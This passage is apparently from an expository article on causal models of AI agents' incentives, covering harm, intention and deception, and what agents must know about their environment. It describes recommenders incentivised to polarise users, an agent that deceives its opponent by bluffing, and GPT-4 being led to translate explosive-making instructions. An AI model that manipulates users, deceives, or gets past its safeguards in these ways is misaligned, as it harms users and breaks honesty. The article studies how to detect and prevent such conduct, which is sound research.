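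The problem disappears if the expensive weapon is a flashier sword, because both opponents then teach the newcomer the same skill. The program therefore observes what players buy when they have that skill and rate the weapons equally.

The researchers first replied that such influence can be a mere side effect. One of the critics answered that the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. In the 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues reply that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do damage. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. They designed their recommender simulation to be unstable.

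Stability is a fair answer to the worry about side effects, but it doesn't tell the program which prediction to use. For that, the designers need more data. Suppose the polarising post polarised every user. The recommender's records would then contain only two cases: unpolarised users who saw a neutral post and clicked at a rate of 0.4, and polarised users who saw a polarising post and clicked at a rate of 0.7. Both of these formulas fit:

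- *U* = 0.4 − 0.1*D* + 0.4*O*, which makes the path-specific objective 0.4 − 0.1*D* and favours the neutral post;
- *U* = 0.4 + 0.3*D*, which leaves the objective at 0.4 + 0.3*D* and favours the polarising post.

An experiment that changed opinions directly would show which formula is correct. A polarised user who saw a neutral post would click at a rate of 0.8 according to the first formula and 0.4 according to the second. In the game, the designers could teach some newcomers to use the mace while keeping their ratings of the weapons equal. The two models of the streaming service, by contrast, give the same results in every such experiment. Armstrong and Gorman's objection therefore concerns missing interventional data, and it would arise even if counterfactuals were always unique.

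### Counterfactual harm

Some decisions cause harm that average outcomes don't reveal. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account, in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They compare each outcome *y* with the outcome she would have had under a default action $\bar a$, such as a placebo:

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y'}P(Y_{\bar a}=y'\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y')-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

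Here *a* is the action, *x* is the context, such as the patient's medical history, and *U* is the utility of the person affected, not the agent's. The benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. On average, benefit minus harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause more harm if benefit increases equally.

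Consider a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If neither treatment's effect depends on whether the patient would have recovered anyway, the results are as follows:

| | Patients who recover | Would have died untreated, but recover | Would have recovered untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
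| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Both treatments raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, but only the second harms anyone. A trial would show only these recovery rates, which, by the bounds given earlier, are compatible with harm to between 0% and 20% of patients. The harm figures of 0% and 10% therefore come from the description of how the treatments work.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ*h* from its utility, where λ is its aversion to harm. In one example, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Her software assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance enlarges the investment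 if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger, but never makes the trade. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if λ is above about 12, and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower. The counterfactual is easy to calculate here because Alice's original return is known once the market has moved.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on actions, contexts and outcomes can reliably avoid harm. For example, designers could penalise deaths more heavily after treatment 2 than after treatment 1. But if the treatments' mechanisms were swapped, recovery rates would stay the same, so the agent would still prefer treatment 1, which would now be the harmful one. The theorem holds if the person's utility depends enough on outcomes. It guarantees that some change in the environment would make the objective harmful, but that change may be unlikely.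 The harm-averse objective avoids the problem only if the agent learns the new mechanisms, and outcome data alone may not reveal them.

They applied harm aversion to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. According to the model, patients could take a dose that caused 90% less harm while giving up only 2% of the average improvement. These figures were calculated from the model rather than observed in patients. They also depend on the assumption that the model's random parameters stay the same whether or not a patient takes the drug, which can't be tested with the trial data.

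### Should decisions depend on harm?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued that doctors should consider harm to individuals when deciding whom to treat. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe the proposal as weighing two probabilities: that the patient would recover only if treated, and that he would recover only if *not* treated. They object that a doctor who maximises the chance of recovery will save the most patients, so any method that recommends something else must save fewer.

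An example from Mueller and Pearl illustrates this. In a trial, 49% of men recover if treated and 21% if untreated. Other records show what happens when men choose for themselves whether to take the treatment. Together, the two sources imply that men who want the treatment never recover without it, and men who don't want it never recover with it. The treatment therefore saves 49% of all men and harms 21%.

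Suppose a doctor counts harm three times as heavily as benefit. Since three times the 21% of men harmed by treatment is more than the 49% who benefit, she treats nobody, and the recovery rate falls from 49% to 21%. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how this could be ethical. In the records, 70% of men recovered when they chose for themselves. The doctor can therefore get the best result by asking each man what he wants, and his answer is an ordinary observation that requires no counterfactuals.

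Sarvet and Stensrud, in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), similarly conclude that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual approach. They also doubt its supporters' claim that it naturally matches medical ethics and legal practice. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid expanded his list of possible dangers to include counterfactual approaches to algorithmic fairness. Mueller and Pearl continued the dispute with a reply in 2025, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) seeks to give such decisions a formal basis.

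The argument about lost lives is strong when avoiding harm lowers the recovery rate. It doesn't apply to the choice between treatments 1 and 2, where a doctor can avoid harm without losing more patients. Dawid and Senn's other objection still applies there, because the doctor can't tell from outcomes alone which treatment is harmful. The doctor would need to know how the treatments work, for example that one of them is toxic.

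### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention through the reasons for an action. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if it would have been willing to do something else had the effect been guaranteed anyway. For a policy π, an alternative π̂ and a set of variables *X*, the condition is

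$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{X_\pi}].$$

On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but *X* takes the values it would have had under π. The set must also be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if any variable is removed from it. An agent intends to affect any variable that belongs to such a set.

In the original polarisation example, showing everyone the polarising post gives a click rate of 0.5. If users already held the opinions that post would give them, showing them the neutral post would give 0.6. The recommender would then prefer the neutral post, so it intends to affect opinions.

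The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the opposite combination, pairing the polarising post with the opinions that would have followed the neutral one. This shows whether the post's effect on opinion matters to utility, whereas intention depends on whether that effect explains the choice of post.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending to affect it. In the earlier variant where people like polarising posts but click less once they are polarised (*U* = 0.4 + 0.3*D* − 0.2*O*), the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The polarising post is optimal, with an average *U* of 0.6. The neutral post would average only 0.3 if people had the opinions that follow the polarising post. Even if those opinions were guaranteed, the recommender would still have no reason to switch to the neutral post, so it doesn't intend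 to affect them.

When an agent has several reasons for an action, whether an effect counts as intended can depend on how the modeller represents those reasons in the graph. In the variant where polarising posts also attract clicks directly (*U* = 0.4 + 0.1*D* + 0.4*O*), the polarising post gives 0.7 and the neutral post with the same opinions gives 0.6, so under the definition the recommender doesn't intend the effect on opinion. If the modeller adds a node for how eye-catching the post is and routes the direct effect through it, guaranteeing both the opinions and the eye-catching quality makes the neutral post just as good, but guaranteeing either one alone doesn't. The definition now implies that the recommender intends both effects, although its behaviour and click rates haven't changed.

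Intention also depends on the alternatives considered. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. He intends to help both schools and clinics if the only alternative considered is doing nothing, but only schools if the other programme is among the alternatives.

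*The Reasons that Agents Act* adapts the definition to structural causal influence models and applies it to particular outcomes in particular noise settings. In the original polarisation example, the recommender intentionally polarises the susceptible users, but it doesn't intentionally leave the others unpolarised, since they would stay unpolarised whichever post it showed. The change also corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intended outcomes, under which an agent could count as intending an outcome it had no influence over. An example is the watch time a video app's recommender gains by luck when a user falls asleep with the app running.

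Intention is a nested counterfactual because it combines one policy with values from another, so models that make the same predictions about every intervention can differ on what an agent intends. Suppose the streaming service's users keep listening only if the playlist contrasts with their mood, but the software matches the playlist to their mood. Nobody keeps listening, so the service opens with song 0 to earn its 0.1. Now suppose it opens with song 1, but each user still gets the playlist she would have had after song 0. If songs don't affect mood, the playlist still matches and the service earns 0. If switching songs reverses each user's mood, the playlist now contrasts with it and the service earns 1. By the definition, the service intends to affect the playlist in the second model but not in the first.

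The graph can still rule out intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome variable to its utility. This is the same test as for an instrumental control incentive.

### Testing for intention and deception

Another way to test for intention is to guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent then behaves differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running right. By this test, it had not intended to get the coin.

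*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies the same test to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had first intended the user to get help. But in another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test works only if the added sentence guarantees the outcome and changes nothing else.

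Formal definitions of deception build on intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) summarises one such definition, under which an agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as if it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. In one of the paper's games, a weak army defends its position to look strong, which fools its opponent into not attacking.

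They compared two ways to prevent this. The first, a path-specific objective that removed the army's influence on its opponent's decision, made the army play honestly. But in a second game, where an agent could gain only by passing on information, this method blocked honest influence as well as deception, so the agent had nothing to learn. The second method checked each candidate policy and rejected the deceptive ones, which allowed honest communication in both games. The check covers every noise setting, so it needs the full functions of the game, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that it might be intractable for realistic problems.

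## How much causal knowledge must the agent itself have?

The incentives discussed so far are facts about an analyst's model of an agent and its environment. The agent may know much less. The recommender that guesses a user's taste from her last click needs only the rule "show the topic of the last click". That rule is optimal whether taste causes history or history causes taste, so the recommender doesn't need to know which is true.

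An agent needs more causal knowledge if it has to keep performing well when its environment changes. As Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a thermostat keeps a room warm only while its surroundings stay the same. If someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it chills the room. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to know what each part of the system does.

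### Adapting to interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. The agent is told which intervention has occurred and must choose a policy for the changed environment.

The interventions are "local", which means that they change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, for example by fixing its value or swapping two values. They also include lotteries between such changes, and hiding some of the agent's observations. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

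- The decision affects utility directly and does not affect any other variable that influences utility.
- No single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment.
- The model includes every common cause of its variables.
- Whoever extracts the causal model from the agent's policies knows the utility function.

In almost all environments, if the agent has zero regret under all these interventions, its policies are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. The exceptions include environments where a variable changes the spread of utility but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

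If the agent has small regret, its policies determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. This model may omit weak causal arrows but includes no false ones.

### Reading the model off the switches

The proof uses the points at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose that before each user's history forms, engineers set her taste to politics with probability *q* and to sport otherwise. The recommender is given *q* but not any user's taste. Let *a* be the probability that a user has a political history if the engineers set her taste to politics, and *b* the probability if they set it to sport.

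After seeing a political history, the recommender should show politics if *qa* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*. After seeing a sport history, it should show politics if *q*(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). An observer who varies *q* finds that an optimal recommender switches at *q* = 0.2 after a political history and at *q* = 0.8 after a sport history. This gives two equations:

$$0.2a=0.8b,\qquad 0.8(1-a)=0.2(1-b).$$

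The solution is *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, the true probabilities. The observer has recovered them without seeing anyone's taste.

Finding the natural share of users who like politics requires observing one more switch by the recommender. The engineers now leave taste alone with probability *r* and set it to sport otherwise. As before, after a political history, the recommender switches when 20% of all users like politics. This happens at *r* = 0.4, so the natural share must be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

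The switches also show whether taste causes history or history causes taste. If history caused taste, setting a user's taste would not change her history, so her history would be no evidence of the taste the engineers had chosen. The recommender would then switch at *q* = 0.5 after either history.

Richens and Everitt's general procedure combines the intervention of interest with one that fixes every variable, because the utility function alone then determines the best decision under the second intervention. Each switch in the agent's decision gives an equation with one unknown probability. The procedure works backwards from utility, one variable at a time. To find a variable's parents, it fixes the values of all the other variables and changes those values one at a time.

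They tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables and one arrow between them. Even when the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options, the procedure found the arrow's direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with the causal model can find the best policy after any of these interventions, and for any other utility function that depends on the same variables. Optimal policies for all the interventions therefore contain the same information as the causal model.

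### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem recovers a causal Bayesian network, not the functions of a structural causal model. In the example, it recovers the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Given these probabilities, a change in taste could change the history of anywhere from 60% to 100% of users, as calculated earlier. An optimal recommender makes the same decisions whatever the true percentage is, even when the engineers intervene on taste or history, so the percentage can't be inferred from its behaviour.

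Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models extracted from capable agents could support formal definitions of incentives, harm and intention. This is plausible for value of information and value of control. But a causal Bayesian network doesn't always determine whether a response incentive exists, and it usually gives only a range for harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover the recommender that polarises its users, because its posts affect clicks by changing opinions. Under the first assumption, no variable can lie between the decision and utility, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive only on utility itself. This excludes the cases that most concern people worried about manipulation. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up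 titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

Levine adds that the extraction procedure assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policies, and lists extraction from a finite number of observed actions as an open problem. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour. The theorem also doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the causal model internally.

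The theorem does not restrict how the agent arrives at its policies. An agent that retrained after every intervention could satisfy the theorem's conditions, but it would get some of its causal information from the new data. The claim that the agent already knows how its environment works is strongest when the agent adapts without retraining.

### Adapting to new goals

Many AI systems have to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed that this also requires knowledge of the environment, though less of it.

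They consider an agent that observes the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

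$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if *P* = 0.5 and the agent handles goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent. An agent that handles long enough goals must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

The proof again uses the agent's choices. For example, the agent could be asked to choose between two goals, making an action work at most 20 times in 50 attempts or making it work more than 20 times. Its choice indicates which outcome is more likely. Repeating this with thresholds other than 20 narrows down how often the action works.

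An agent that cares only about the next step need not know these probabilities. Its preference for one action over another shows which is more likely to succeed immediately, but not how likely either is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive a useful bound on any single probability from such an agent's policy.

They also point out that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose each post changes a user's mood and her opinion within the same time step. To plan for any goal, a recommender needs to know how likely each combination of mood and opinion is after each post. It doesn't need to know whether mood affects opinion or the reverse, unless someone begins to control users' moods directly.

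### Predicting an agent from one environment

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires policies for a very large set of interventions, but observers usually see an agent's behaviour in only one environment, or a few. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows what observers can infer from that behaviour. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it were using a structural causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the observed environment.

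In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and a hidden factor affects both blood pressure and health. The AI might be using either of two models. Both predict the same blood pressure and health after each treatment, but they differ on what would happen if another drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at the same level.

| Situation | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | AI chooses |
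|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, other model | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers who have seen the AI treat only its usual patients can't predict how it will treat the new ones. Prediction is easier if most of the usual patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. If the AI learns only that *something* about blood pressure has changed, observers can't rule out either treatment.

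Bellot and colleagues also find that observers can never conclude from an agent's behaviour that it believes its decisions are counterfactually unfair, because any behaviour in a single environment is compatible with the agent believing they are fair.

Beliefs about harm are less open. Suppose people do well 60% of the time after the agent's decision and 40% of the time after a default. By the earlier bounds for the pill, the agent may believe that its decision harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of people. (The general formula that Bellot and colleagues print instead bounds the share who would do well under both decisions, though it happens to give the same range here.)

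### When counterfactuals help the agent

An agent can sometimes do better by asking what would happen if it acted against its own inclination. Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl gave an example in 2015, in which a casino has two slot machines that respond to gamblers' habits. A gambler's inclination to play one machine or the other depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. She doesn't notice either influence, but the machines adjust their payouts to both. Suppose the four situations are equally likely and the chances of winning are as follows, with the machine she is inclined to play in bold:

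| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

A gambler who follows her inclination wins 15% of the time on average. If she always plays the same machine, or tosses a coin to choose one, she wins 30% of the time. An inspector who assigned gamblers to machines at random would find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, and would have no reason to suspect that the casino's customers win only half as often.

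But a gambler who notices which machine she is inclined to play, and plays the other one, wins 45% of the time. She could do no better even if she knew whether she was drunk and whether the machines were blinking. Her inclination is useful because it carries information about both.

In the notation of potential responses, she chooses the machine *x* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_x\mid X=x'],$$

where *Y* is 1 if she wins and *x′* is the machine she is inclined to play. This is a counterfactual because it concerns the result of playing one machine for people who would naturally have played another. A standard learning algorithm that estimates only the average payout of each machine would settle for 30%.

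She can still measure this counterfactual by experiment, as in the earlier simulation of social media use. Because her inclination comes before she plays, she can note it, toss a coin to choose a machine, and record the results separately for each inclination.

With only two machines, the subtraction used earlier for the drug also gives the 45% figure from the casino's records and the inspector's trial.

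A structural causal influence model represents the same problem without a counterfactual. The modeller adds the gambler's inclination as a chance node with an arrow into her decision. This node then has value of information, because observing her inclination raises her best chance of winning from 30% to 45%.

Once the model includes everything the agent can observe, an agent that maximises expected utility needs no causal knowledge beyond the interventional level, because models that make the same predictions about every intervention have the same optimal policies. The agent may need counterfactual knowledge if its designers give it an objective that is itself counterfactual, such as avoiding harm. In the earlier streaming example with a path-specific objective, the best opening song depended on a counterfactual that no experiment could determine.

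### Causal reinforcement learning

The casino problem is now part of causal reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can use causal knowledge to learn good policies. In their 2026 introduction to the field, Bareinboim and colleagues describe the environment with a structural causal model but don't assume that the agent knows it. The agent typically has only a causal graph, which it combines with data from watching others, its own experiments, or both.

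The field covers several problems that standard reinforcement learning often leaves out. An agent may have to decide which variables to intervene on. Before running its own experiments, it may have to learn what it can from records of someone else's decisions, without knowing everything that influenced those decisions. Or it may have to imitate an expert without seeing the expert's reward.

Bareinboim and colleagues generalize the reasoning from the casino problem into a "counterfactual decision criterion" for agents that have biases of their own or face an adversary who exploits them. They also study a trade-off between optimality and autonomy that arises when an agent uses it. They leave some larger problems for future work, including how an agent can learn the causal model itself.

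### Incentives without counterfactual reasoning

An agent can have a counterfactually defined incentive without reasoning about counterfactuals, or even about causes. For example, the recommender that shows each user the favourite topic she stated when she signed up needs only one line of code, and it remains optimal however users' groups and topics change. In the flipping model, this recommender has a response incentive on the group, although it needs no information about groups.

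The same is true of the recommender that can polarise its users. A simple program could try both posts on many users, compare the posts' average click rates, and show the polarising post from then on. It has an instrumental control incentive on opinion although it stores only two averages and does not represent opinions.

The program's lack of causal knowledge matters when circumstances change. Suppose users came to hold the opinions that the polarising post would give them, whichever post they saw. The neutral post would then do better, as calculated earlier. A recommender that knew how posts, opinions and clicks were related could switch to the neutral post immediately, but the simple program would keep showing the polarising post until it had gathered new data. Because it would not switch, the program would fail the behavioural test for intention, even though it intends to affect opinions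 by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, applied to the true model.
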